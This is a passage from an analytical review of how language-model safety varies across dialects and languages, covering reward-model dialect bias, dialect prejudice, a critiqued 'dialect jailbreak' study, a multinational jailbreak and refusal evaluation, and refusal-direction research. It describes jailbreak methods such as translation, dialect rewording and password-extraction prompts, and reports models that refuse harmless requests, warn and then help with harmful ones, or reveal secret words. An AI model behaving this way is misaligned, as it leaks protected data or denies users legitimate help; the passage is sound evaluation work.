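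A second test used texts from known sources: conversation transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the tweets or lyrics. The transcripts contain the grammar of the dialect but less of the slang and spelling found online, so these filters seem to react more to vocabulary than to grammar. The test had no comparable transcripts in standard English, so it cannot show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally. Conversation transcripts are also rare on the web, so the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

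The text that remains after filtering is often a poor sample of the dialect. In the filtered version of C4, native-speaking annotators judged that 51% of the texts with dialect features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of these did not look human-written, and some of the others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The annotators also marked about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they agreed no more often than chance, so that figure is weak evidence. A developer who kept more of this text would train a model partly on imitations.

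### Reward models

A model pre-trained on little African American English then goes through preference tuning, which trains it to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 items.

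A program converted each prompt and both answers into African American English with ten rules for grammar and ten for spelling that imitates pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had earlier rated the spelling rules on social media posts, giving them 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

Some of the 17 are chat models that developers tuned directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. For these, the score of an answer y to a prompt x is

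score = log( π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the probability that the tuned model gives the answer and π_ref is the probability from a reference model without that tuning. An answer scores high if tuning has made it more probable.

The researchers counted a model as correct when it scored the better answer higher than the worse one. All 17 models were correct less often in African American English. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, averaged 4, and was statistically significant for 12 models.

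The errors went in both directions. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English but an answer with a PIN higher in the dialect. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another scored a supportive answer higher in standard English but a bare refusal higher in the dialect. The first error could train a chatbot to give harmful answers, and the second to refuse harmless requests. The 4-point average combines helpfulness with safety, so it does not show how either type of error would change a chatbot's refusal rate.

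Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same text in the two varieties, using a second set of 2,365 pairs. Most were tweets in African American English that people had translated into standard English. The table counts the models with a statistically significant preference.

| Texts | Prefer standard English | Prefer African American English | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-converted answers | 17 | 0 | 0 |
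| Human-written pairs | 6 | 9 | 2 |

On the machine-converted answers, the preference for standard English was large, at 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations. On the human-written pairs, more models scored the dialect higher. Mire and colleagues attribute the difference partly to format, because reward models normally score a chatbot's answer to a prompt, and the human-written pairs were social media posts with no prompt. But the models may also have scored the converted answers lower because the converter's sentences were awkward. Few people would write a chatbot's formal answer with the spelling of a casual tweet. Adding an equal number of random misspellings to the standard answers would help show whether the models penalize the dialect or odd text in general.

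Even when the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models gave higher scores to answers in standard English. Tuning a chatbot on such scores would teach it to reply in standard English no matter how the user writes. These scores also come from the machine-converted texts. Users might not mind replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

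### What models infer about a speaker

A language model can also associate a way of writing with traits of the writer. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* by adapting a method from linguistics in which listeners rate speakers of different varieties. They placed a tweet in a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and measured the probability of different adjectives as the next word. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English with their standard English translations, and a second set in which the tweets in the two varieties did not match in meaning. These prompts never mentioned race, but in a separate test the researchers asked the models about African Americans directly.

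The table shows the five adjectives that each of the two newest models associated most strongly with African Americans or with the dialect.

| Model | Race stated | Dialect only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

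African American English alone led language models to produce associations more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans in four studies between 1933 and 2012. Hofmann and colleagues examined whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, explained the results, and found that neither did. Each of the eight features they tested had an effect by itself, including *be* for habitual actions and *ain't* for negation.

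The models' decisions also changed with the dialect. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they favoured a death sentence over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The percentages are averages over several models, some of them small and old, and come from comparing the probabilities of two possible outcomes. A chatbot answering freely might decline to convict anyone on the basis of a tweet.

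Training with human feedback made the adjectives that the models associated with race more positive only when race was stated explicitly. The researchers compared GPT-3, which lacked this training, with GPT-3.5, which had it, and rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The gap between the rows grew because the associations with stated race improved, while those with the dialect stayed about the same. The small change in the second row could be due to chance. Larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect, but their associations with it were more prejudiced.

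The 2,019 translated tweets also make up most of the human-written pairs in the study by Mire and colleagues, where nine of 17 reward models preferred the dialect version. A model can score a text highly even though other models associate the same wording with bad traits, so developers need separate tests to find both problems.

The newest model Hofmann and colleagues tested was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results do not show how current models judge speakers of African American English. Haq and Saldías tested two newer open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, but they measured how the models answer users rather than what the models infer about users.

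### The "dialect jailbreak"

Haq and Saldías suspected that safety training makes models react to words that state a user's identity, such as "Black", but not to a dialect that implies it. They concluded that a "dialect jailbreak" reduces refusals to near zero.

The prompts used 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia articles on gender, race, politics and religion, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". An instruction to write a short one-sentence response preceded each opening, and it had six versions. Three were in standard English and said that the user was a sales executive who needed help, describing him as a Black, White or Singaporean man. Two stated no identity but were in African American English or Singlish. The sixth was a plain instruction in standard English. The openings were in standard English and stayed the same across all six versions.

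Qwen never refused, so the refusal results come from Gemma alone. The table shows Gemma's failures for each instruction, out of 2,201 prompts. An evasion is usually a request for the full prompt.

| Instruction | Evasions | Policy refusals | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black identity stated | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| White identity stated | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean identity stated | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
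| African American English | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
| Plain standard English | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |
| Singlish | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |

Haq and Saldías emphasise that the African American English instruction led to far fewer failures than the one stating a Black identity, but those two instructions differ in more than dialect. Comparing the dialect instruction with the plain standard English one isolates the effect of dialect. Failures were slightly higher in the dialect, at 119 compared with 100. The 95% interval for the difference is about −0.4 to +2.1 percentage points, so the dialect may have made no difference. Policy refusals were too rare to compare, with three in the dialect and five in plain standard English.

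The study's statistical model obscures this. It divides the instructions into "explicit" and "implicit" ones and counts the plain instruction as the implicit version for a White user. Haq and Saldías report a main coefficient of −4.17 for switching to an implicit dialect, which means the odds of a refusal fall by more than 98%. Because White users are the reference group, that coefficient compares a stated White identity with the plain instruction, both in standard English. For African American English, the same model estimates a refusal rate 0.6 points higher than for plain standard English.

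The "near zero" probabilities probably also arise because the model gives each sentence opening its own baseline. Most openings rarely led to a refusal but a few often did, so the predicted probability for a typical opening is far below the average refusal rate, which was 5.4% in the dialect.

The Singlish instruction reduced failures from 4.5% to 0.8%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers wrote only one instruction in each dialect, so another Singlish wording might not have the same effect. The African American English instruction also contains an error, "hit with a me a quick lil'", which is not part of the dialect's grammar. Testing ten or more instructions per dialect, written by native speakers, would show how much the results depend on wording.

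A more basic problem is that the study contains no harmful requests. It asks models to complete sentences from Wikipedia, which they should do, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Every failure in the table is therefore a failure to help with a harmless task, and the study can't measure a harmful-answer rate or a safety gap. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that they do not know whether the effect extends to malicious requests.

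Research on toxicity classifiers suggests a different risk, that guard models over-flag African American English. To find out which problem a chatbot has, testers would need to try both harmful and harmless requests in the dialect, with and without the guard model.

### Stated identity and evasive replies

The largest difference in the table is between the instructions that state an identity and those that do not. Even with a stated White identity, the failure rate was more than four times that of the plain instruction, so race alone cannot explain the difference. Only the instructions with a stated identity mention a job, although Haq and Saldías write that they held occupation constant across all conditions. The plain instruction also leaves out the request for help, which the two dialect instructions include. Testing an instruction from a sales executive who needs help but does not mention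 race would have shown how much the rest of the introduction matters.

Haq and Saldías call the evasions "soft refusals" and attribute them to safety training. They argue that unclear prompts can't be the cause, because every instruction came with the same openings. For 706 of these openings, Gemma completed the sentence after one instruction but not after another. This shows that the instruction matters, but not that a safety mechanism was responsible. An opening such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion" looks like a message sent too early, and after a personal introduction, a model may be more likely to treat it as unfinished and ask for the rest.

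One comparison avoids these problems because its two instructions differ by a single word, stating either a Black or a White identity. Gemma failed on 28.9% of prompts with the Black identity and 20.7% with the White identity, and the 95% interval for the difference is about 6 to 11 points. Stating a Black identity therefore led to worse service from this model, whatever the mechanism. Hofmann and colleagues had found that GPT-4 associated stated race with flattering adjectives, so positive associations in one test do not guarantee equal treatment in another.

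### More negative answers

Haq and Saldías also claim that dialect users receive less "sanitized" content. To measure this, they used a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to portray its subject negatively. They then subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia sentence:

negative-regard gap = score of the model's answer − score of the Wikipedia sentence

Compared with plain standard English, the gap was 0.006 higher in African American English and 0.016 higher in Singlish, averaged over both models. The direction supports the claim, but the differences are very small, and Haq and Saldías describe only the Singlish difference as statistically significant. More negative answers are also not necessarily harmful, because an accurate sentence about a politician's conviction scores as more negative than a vague one.

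The larger shifts they report on politics and religion come from comparing all the instructions that state an identity with all those that don't. The second group includes the plain instruction, so dialect may not be the reason for the shifts. The comparison also leaves out the prompts that Gemma refused. This removed 29% of its replies when a Black identity was stated, probably including many on the most controversial subjects, so the remaining answers may look milder. African American English and plain standard English lost similar shares, so the exclusion hardly affects the comparison between them.

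The accuracy results are also weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, answers to dialect prompts were closer in meaning to the Wikipedia text than answers to standard English prompts. On the researchers' similarity measure, Singlish scored about 0.007 higher than plain standard English, but African American English scored about 0.003 lower.

Haq and Saldías illustrate the difference in tone with the models' answers about a former US congressman who resigned during an investigation into his campaign funds. They write that the answers to the dialect instructions were blunter, and quote a phrase about a corruption conviction and another about time in prison. But in their list of answers, the phrase about the conviction comes from Qwen's reply to the plain standard English instruction. The phrase about prison appears in Gemma's replies to both the instruction in African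 American English and the one with a stated White identity. Gemma's answer to the Singlish instruction is the mildest of the twelve and mentions only the congressman's years in office and his father.

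## The government institutes' joint test across languages

In January 2026, Vij, Chua and colleagues published *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, which reports a joint test of two open models in ten languages by government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Union. The models gave acceptable replies slightly less often outside English, and the gaps were clearest on prompts designed to make the model break a rule it had just received. The model used to judge replies was unreliable, and in a Japanese sample it missed more than half of those that human annotators found unacceptable. The institutes used only one written form of each language, so the results offer little evidence about dialects or everyday mixed-language writing.

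### How the institutes ran the test

Singapore's institute led the work, ran the models and analysed Malay. Canada's institute analysed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and Australia's analysed Mandarin Chinese. France analysed French, Japan Japanese, Kenya Kiswahili (Swahili) and South Korea Korean. English was the baseline. The UK and the European Union also took part.

The institutes tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 27B. They report results for "Model A" and "Model B" without saying which is which. One model officially supports several languages and the other only English, so readers cannot check whether official support is associated with better safety. The testing took place in the months before February 2025, when the Australian government first published a web page about it, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Both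 models are now far behind the leading ones.

The full set had 699 prompts per language, drawn from three existing test sets.

| Category | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 |
| Privacy | 148 |
| Intellectual property | 100 |
| Violent crime | 100 |
| Non-violent crime | 100 |

Some of these prompts are harmless, but the main results combine them with the harmful ones and so give no over-refusal rate.

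The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts using human and machine translation, and native speakers checked them. Translators had to leave names, computer code and numerals unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless they knew the official equivalent. As a result, many prompts contained English words. Vij and colleagues acknowledge that an English name can turn a translated prompt into mixed-language text and make the test less effective.

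Small changes in translation also affected the results. In Malay, a request to forge handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds less harmful. Telugu translators worked from English versions of prompts originally written in Japanese, so any mistake in the English carried over into the Telugu. One model misread a Japanese student's name and school in a Telugu prompt, then refused to give information about the student.

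A third model, from a different family, served as the judge. It labelled each reply as acceptable or unacceptable and as a refusal or not. Annotators at the institutes then reviewed the replies, and their decision counted wherever they disagreed with the judge. The main measure is

acceptability rate = acceptable replies ÷ all replies

An acceptable reply had to be safe and relevant, but the annotators did not always require relevance. Canada's Telugu annotator reports that many replies counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. The acceptability rate therefore includes some irrelevant replies along with refusals and safe answers. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases during the exercise and recommend more labels for future tests.

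### Acceptability by language and category

Model A had an acceptability rate above 80% in every language and averaged 85.1%. Model B stayed above 60% and averaged 73.7%. Both models came within about 10 to 15% of their English results in each language, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language.

Some languages were tested on only part of the prompt set. Cantonese had only 148 prompts, on privacy and intellectual property, and Farsi had 248, with none on jailbreaking or violent crime. Jailbreaking prompts make up 36% of the full set and had the lowest acceptability rates, so leaving them out makes a language look safer. Canada's annotator describes 27 unacceptable replies out of 496 in Farsi, about 5%, but that figure can't be compared with the averages above. Vij and colleagues write that they may have excluded partly translated languages from their main figures.

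The jailbreaking prompts also differ from the other categories because they usually test whether a model can be made to break a rule it was given, such as keeping a password secret. The original test set puts the rule in a separate system prompt, which a developer writes and a model should prioritize. The institutes combined the rule and the request that followed it into one message, so the model had less reason to prioritize the rule.

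In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model had an acceptability rate of only about 50% on these prompts. That is a serious weakness for a company that relies on a chatbot to protect customer data, but it doesn't mean the model gave dangerous instructions half the time.

Japan's institute also ran the test itself, and its figures show how much the gap depended on the model. Each figure is the share of jailbreaking prompts that succeeded.

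| Model | English | Japanese | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 26.3% | 63.7% | 37 | 29 to 45 |
| Model 2 | 23% | 33% | 10 | 2 to 18 |

The intervals treat the two sets of 251 prompts as separate samples. A success rate of 63.7% means about 36% of replies were acceptable, well below the 50% in the main results. Japan used a slightly different computing setup and scored its own run automatically, and either could explain some of the difference.

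The Korean results support the same conclusion. South Korea's institute found 127 cases in which the models' replies to a jailbreaking prompt differed between Korean and English. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29, a split too uneven to be chance. In French, both models did 8 to 10 points worse than in English. French results ranged from above 90% acceptable on one technique to 20% on another, so a different mix of techniques could give a very different average.

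Swahili had the largest differences between the two models, up to 31 percentage points in a single category. Kenya's annotators observed that one model tended to refuse outright and the other to suggest legal alternatives. They also found misread prompts, replies that mixed English and Swahili, and a few that only repeated the prompt. A weaker command of Swahili may explain part of the 31-point difference, but the institutes did not score comprehension separately, so their results don't show how much.

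Privacy was the only category where English did worse. The acceptability rate for English was about 8 points below that of the highest-scoring other language for Model A and 14 points below for Model B. This may be because the English annotators were stricter. Annotators and the judge also disagreed most on English privacy prompts, often because a reply began with a warning and then tried to help.

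Some of the privacy results depend on very few replies. France reports that both models did 6 to 8 percentage points better in French on one set of privacy questions, but the set has only 36 prompts, so the difference is two or three replies per model. In Japan's own run, Model 1 scored 91.7% in Japanese and 89.6% in English on a set of 48 prompts, a difference of one reply.

### Warnings followed by help

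A recurring problem was that the models objected to a request and then helped with it. In Cantonese, French, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, they sometimes said that a request was illegal or unethical and then gave partial instructions for it. In Malay, a model sometimes wrote that it could not help and then provided what the user had asked for. In Swahili, models sometimes refused to reveal a secret word but disclosed it in the same reply.

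The institutes did not count such replies as refusals, because their rules did not allow a refusal to contain any compliance. A search for phrases like "I cannot" would have counted many of them as refusals. Studies that rely on keywords can therefore overstate refusal rates in these languages, unless they also miss refusals that use other words.

Most of the genuine refusals were helpful. They usually gave a reason or a legal alternative, and France found that all of them included a justification. The explanations were worse in Farsi than in English.

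Refusals in Farsi were also less direct. English replies tended to begin with "I cannot", while Farsi replies explained first and often never stated a refusal. When a user asked about creating malware, one model explained in English why this was unethical but gave only general information about software development in Farsi. When asked about denying girls an education, a model strongly condemned the idea in English but only mildly disagreed in Farsi, replying that girls could benefit from education. The Farsi annotator accepted replies like this under the guidelines but warned that they could reinforce a harmful belief.

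Vij and colleagues suggest that models avoid direct refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean because speakers would find them impolite. The evidence for this is thin, and a French refusal that France gives as an example begins with a plain "I cannot". Alternatively, safety training may have taught the models a fixed form of refusal in English that they reproduce less reliably in Farsi. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare the models' responses with how Farsi speakers decline such requests.

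Other Farsi replies were safe overall but contained one unsafe detail. When a user asked what to do about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, the English reply advised against contacting the neighbour and recommended reporting it. The Farsi reply was similar but suggested talking to the neighbour directly. The judge model accepted this reply and others like it.

### Where the judge and the annotators disagreed

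Annotators disagreed with the judge most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The rate was 5% or less in the other four languages. The most common cause was a response that gave a warning followed by harmful content, which the judge often accepted.

Japan published the full counts for 800 replies to the prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property, 400 from each model.

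| Label | Model 1: annotators | Model 1: judge | Model 2: annotators | Model 2: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 152 | 67 | 224 | 150 |
| Acceptable, not a refusal | 167 | 292 | 146 | 239 |
| Unacceptable | 81 | 41 | 30 | 11 |

Across both models, the judge and the annotators agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in 741 of 800 cases, or 93%. But the judge flagged only 52 of the 111 replies that the annotators found unacceptable, or 47%. Overall agreement was high mostly because many replies were clearly acceptable. A researcher who used only the judge would have reported that 10% of Model 1's replies were unacceptable, instead of 20%. In the earlier test by Akinode and colleagues, judge models also found less harm in African languages than native speakers did.

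The judge never rejected a reply that an annotator accepted, so Japan's institute considers it promising as a screening tool. Its rejections do seem trustworthy, but a team that had people check only the rejected replies would miss most of the harm, because most of it was in replies the judge accepted. The annotators could also see the judge's labels and which model had written each reply. They may have deferred to the judge when unsure, so the true number of harmful replies it missed could be higher. Japan's institute recommends hiding the labels and the models' identities in future tests.

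The judge also missed many refusals in Japanese, recognising only 217 of the 376 that the annotators found. In Farsi, it missed refusals unless they came at the start of a reply. Kenya's annotators, by contrast, report that the judge counted significantly more refusals in Swahili than they did, although it also missed one that began with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't". Because the judge undercounted refusals in some languages and overcounted them in others, researchers cannot correct a judge's refusal rates with the same adjustment for every language.

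The judge's errors on jailbreaking prompts came partly from narrow scoring questions, which asked whether a reply met a specific condition, such as revealing a password. In one French case, the password was "Delta012". A model replied that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012", and the judge counted the password as not revealed. In a Malay case, the judge looked for one technical term and missed a reply that described the same concept in other words.

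The Farsi section also gives an example of possible cultural bias. Asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who uses illegal ammunition, a model named the hero Caleb in English and gave him an Afghan name in Farsi. The judge accepted the English ballad and rejected the Farsi one for endorsing illegal weapons. The ballads also differed in language and probably in wording, so this case alone does not show that the name changed the verdict. A simple test would be to give the judge the same text with only the name changed.

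A low disagreement rate does not necessarily mean that the judge handles a language well. Cantonese was among the four languages with disagreement rates of 5% or less, yet Canada's annotator describes the judge as the most problematic part of the Cantonese test. The Cantonese test also had no jailbreaking prompts, which produced the most disagreements in every non-English language that included them. The French rate of 8.3% may mainly reflect disagreement over which replies were refusals, because France reports about 92% agreement on that question and 97% on whether replies were acceptable.

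The human labels have weaknesses too. Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu each had only one annotator. South Korea had four reviewers, who often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. As in the Nigerian test, different people scored each language, so part of a gap between languages can come from different standards. For instance, the French and English annotators reached opposite verdicts on two replies with similar content because they disagreed about how much detail made a reply usable. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences between the replies, so up to a fifth may come from the annotators.

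### Cantonese and other varieties

Cantonese is the closest of the tested languages to a regional variety. It has more than 85 million native speakers and shares much of its vocabulary with Mandarin, but its grammar differs and it has no standard written form. Canada's annotator chose Hong Kong Cantonese, written in traditional Chinese characters. The machine translations needed heavy editing because they kept slipping into Mandarin.

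Both models did reasonably well on the 148 Cantonese prompts, and unacceptable replies were about as common as in English. But the models rarely answered fully in Cantonese.

| Language of the reply | One model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 3% |
| Mandarin | 42% | 43% |
| Cantonese mixed with Mandarin | 7% | 42% |

The models could apparently process Cantonese well enough to respond safely in a language they handled better. The results for Nigerian Pidgin were similar, with most refusals carrying over from English, but the Cantonese test included no prompts from the two crime categories. Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, likewise found that directly translating harmful requests into regional or classical varieties of Chinese produced harmful answers in at most 8% of cases.

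The Cantonese test also showed that a label of "harmful" can depend on where the user lives. The annotator judged replies from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The test set treats a request for the full text of a T. S. Eliot poem as a copyright violation, but the request is legal in Canada because his poems are out of copyright there. A test for Cantonese speakers in Malaysia might need different labels for the same prompts.

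In the other languages, the prompts mostly followed formal usage. Canada's Farsi annotator notes that people may write to chatbots in informal Farsi, which differs substantially from the formal language of the translations. The test also leaves out Dari and Tajik, closely related varieties spoken in Afghanistan and Tajikistan. Telugu speakers often mix in English or Hindi online, and informal Malay includes many English words. The English prompts include no Singlish, although Singapore led the exercise.

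Some of the test's text mixed languages, mostly by accident. Besides the English names, at least one jailbreaking prompt gave its rule in Japanese and asked its question in Hindi. The model correctly declined, in Hindi, to share another customer's bank balance. Japan's institute lists this as a case of the model switching languages, but the prompt itself was in both languages, and the model answered in the language of the question. These cases don't measure how models respond when bilingual people mix languages as they normally do.

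For future tests, Singapore's institute suggests ending each Malay prompt with an instruction to reply in Malay. This would make the replies easier to compare, since the models sometimes replied in Indonesian or English. But most users would not add such an instruction, and a test that adds it could hide how often the model answers in a language the user can't read. Running each prompt with and without the instruction would avoid this problem.

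### Anthropic's results by language

Anthropic's standard safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, according to *Section 8*, part of an online summary of the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks). The summary describes the differences between languages as minimal. Overall, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of harmless ones.

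The seven languages include no dialect, creole or African language. Because the average failure rate was about 2%, a model could fail twice as often in one language as it did on average, and the gap would be only about 2 percentage points. The type of request made a much larger difference. On requests about illegal and controlled substances, Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

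Other Anthropic system cards from 2026 report what the models know in different languages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic began reporting the gap in accuracy between English and several low-resource languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both state that output quality varies by language, and both list multilingual tests under capabilities. These scores cannot replace a safety test, because a model that answers exam questions well in Hindi may still refuse too little or too much in that language.

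Anthropic (2026) also summarises selected safety results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on its website, but does not break them down by language. For African languages, outside tests such as *AfriGuard* and the one by Akinode and colleagues are more informative. They found that some commercial models kept nearly all of their safety behaviour in these languages, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse than in English.

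## Refusal signals inside the model

A model that understands a harmful request may still fail to refuse it. To refuse, it must also register the request as harmful and act on that, and safety training in English may have taught it to do so only for the internal patterns that English text produces. Researchers can look for these patterns directly in open models. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) found that harmful prompts in four African languages mostly kept less than 10% of the signal found in English. Other teams found that much of the signal survives, even in two of the same models and two of the same languages. The harmless prompts each team used for comparison could explain much of the disagreement.

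### How researchers measure the signal

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, about 30 in small open models. At each layer, it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state, for every piece of the text. Researchers usually measure the hidden state of the last piece, because it can draw on the whole prompt.

Each hidden state is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. In English, harmful and harmless prompts tend to form separate groups of points, and subtracting the average harmless point from the average harmful one gives a direction. If harmful prompts in Hausa differ from harmless ones along the same direction, the model may be using the same signal for harm in both languages.

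Oppong and colleagues measure how much of the English step remains in another language ℓ:

r_en = average of harmful English prompts − average of safe English prompts

r_ℓ = average of harmful prompts in ℓ − average of safe prompts in ℓ

retained signal = (r_en · r_ℓ) ÷ (r_en · r_en) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A value of 100% means the step in ℓ goes as far along the English direction as the English step does. A negative value means it goes the opposite way. An invented example with two numbers per hidden state shows the calculation.

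| | Safe average | Harmful average | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (5, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Other language | (3, −2) | (2, 0) | (−1, 2) |

The top of the fraction is 4 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 2, and the bottom is 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25, so the retained signal is 8%. The step in the other language is still 45% as long as the English one, but most of it goes in a different direction.

Unlike Faruna's "refusal centroid drift", this measure comes from inside the model.

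### The English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong and colleagues built their dataset, LoDNA, from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected Google translations of the questions to produce a literal version, then rewrote each one as people in their community would phrase it. Some rewrites were slight; in one Swahili pair, the only change is from *bandia* ("fake") to *feki*, which comes from the English word.

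The table gives the retained signal at layer 16 in three models, as percentages for literal / localised prompts.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4 / −7.6 | 2.1 / 1.9 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Hausa | −1.6 / −3.7 | −0.6 / −2.9 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Swahili | 27.3 / 27.7 | −7.4 / −7.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |
| Twi | 5.8 / 4.9 | 3.7 / 2.4 | 8.6 / 6.6 |

Of the 24 values, only the one for Swahili in Llama is above 10%, and half are negative. Localising the prompts changed the result by about 3 points at most, far less than the choice of language and model did.

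The published figures also imply that the steps in the African languages were roughly 30% to 60% as long as the English ones. The models therefore placed harmful and safe prompts in different regions, but the difference between those regions lay mostly outside the English direction.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. They note that the literal and localised steps had almost the same direction, with cosine similarities from 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means the same direction). But both steps start from the same safe average, and the two versions of a prompt often share most of their words, so the similarity would be high even if a model recognised only the topic, or only the language and style.

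### Safe prompts and comprehension

The study's most serious weakness is that its safe prompts come from different collections depending on the language. The English prompts are from a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, while the Hausa and Swahili ones are from Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions. The Twi prompts are from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences. The difference between these sentences and harmful questions reflects subject and format as well as harm.

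Suppose the tester in the example above had picked different safe prompts in the second language, averaging (−1, −1). The step would be (3, 1) and the retained signal would be 60% instead of 8%, even though the model and the harmful prompts were the same. Translating one set of safe prompts into every language would remove most of this problem.

The harmful set is also mixed, since it includes a question that a model could properly answer about whether a company can sue a competitor for defamation. Oppong and colleagues call the English step a "refusal direction", but they computed it from the prompts' labels, not from which prompts the models refused.

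Even with matched prompts, a weak signal could mean either that safety training did not carry over or that the model did not understand the text. At least three controls would help to separate these explanations:

- **A comprehension test on the same prompts.** If the signal stayed weak for prompts whose topic the model could correctly state, poor comprehension would be a less likely cause.
- **A distinction unrelated to harm,** such as questions about food and questions about sport. If this carried over from English and harm did not, the failure would be specific to safety.
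- **A language other than English in which the model reliably refuses.** This would show what a successful transfer looks like on the same scale.

The study has none of these. Oppong and colleagues trained simple classifiers that separated harmful from safe English prompts almost perfectly, but this shows only that the models distinguish the two English sets, not that they understand Twi.

Native speakers' comments on the models' replies in the study suggest that comprehension was often poor. They rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages. Qwen misidentified one Twi prompt as Wolof, a language of Senegal, and replied in French. Some of Mistral's Amharic output was not real words, and Oppong and colleagues suspect that the way tokenizers break up the Amharic script also distorted the measurements.

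The paper cites one Swahili reply from Mistral as proof that a model can understand a harmful request and comply, but according to the note beside that reply, the model had only limited understanding of the prompt.

A second measure in the study, closer to behaviour, adds up the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed list of refusal phrases, such as *Samahani* ("Sorry") in Swahili. The average was about 1%, which the researchers take to mean that the models fail to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. But the measure misses refusals worded differently, and the researchers report no English figure for comparison. The results also fit poorly with those from the hidden states. For literal prompts, the phrases were most probable in Hausa, at 3.6%, although it had shown the weakest transfer, and were at only 0.2% in Swahili, which had the only strong signal.

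### Evidence for a shared signal

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated one set of harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages, which avoids mismatched safe prompts. They found that the refusal directions in different languages were roughly parallel. Changing the strength of the English direction also changed how often models refused in the other languages. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the direction affects what a model does.

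Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set, and the pattern was weakest there. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 83% of the harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 10% in Thai and 2% in English. Thai could therefore have served as the control language for Llama, although Oppong and colleagues write that no suitable control language exists for models of this size.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their scores only partly support this. Higher scores mean more compact and distinct groups, and Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Yet it refused harmful prompts far less often in Yoruba than in German, where it failed to refuse only 3.5% of them.

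*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) applies the same approach to Qwen2.5 14B and reports a more graded result for Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The last column uses the same separation measure.

| Language | Harmful prompts not refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
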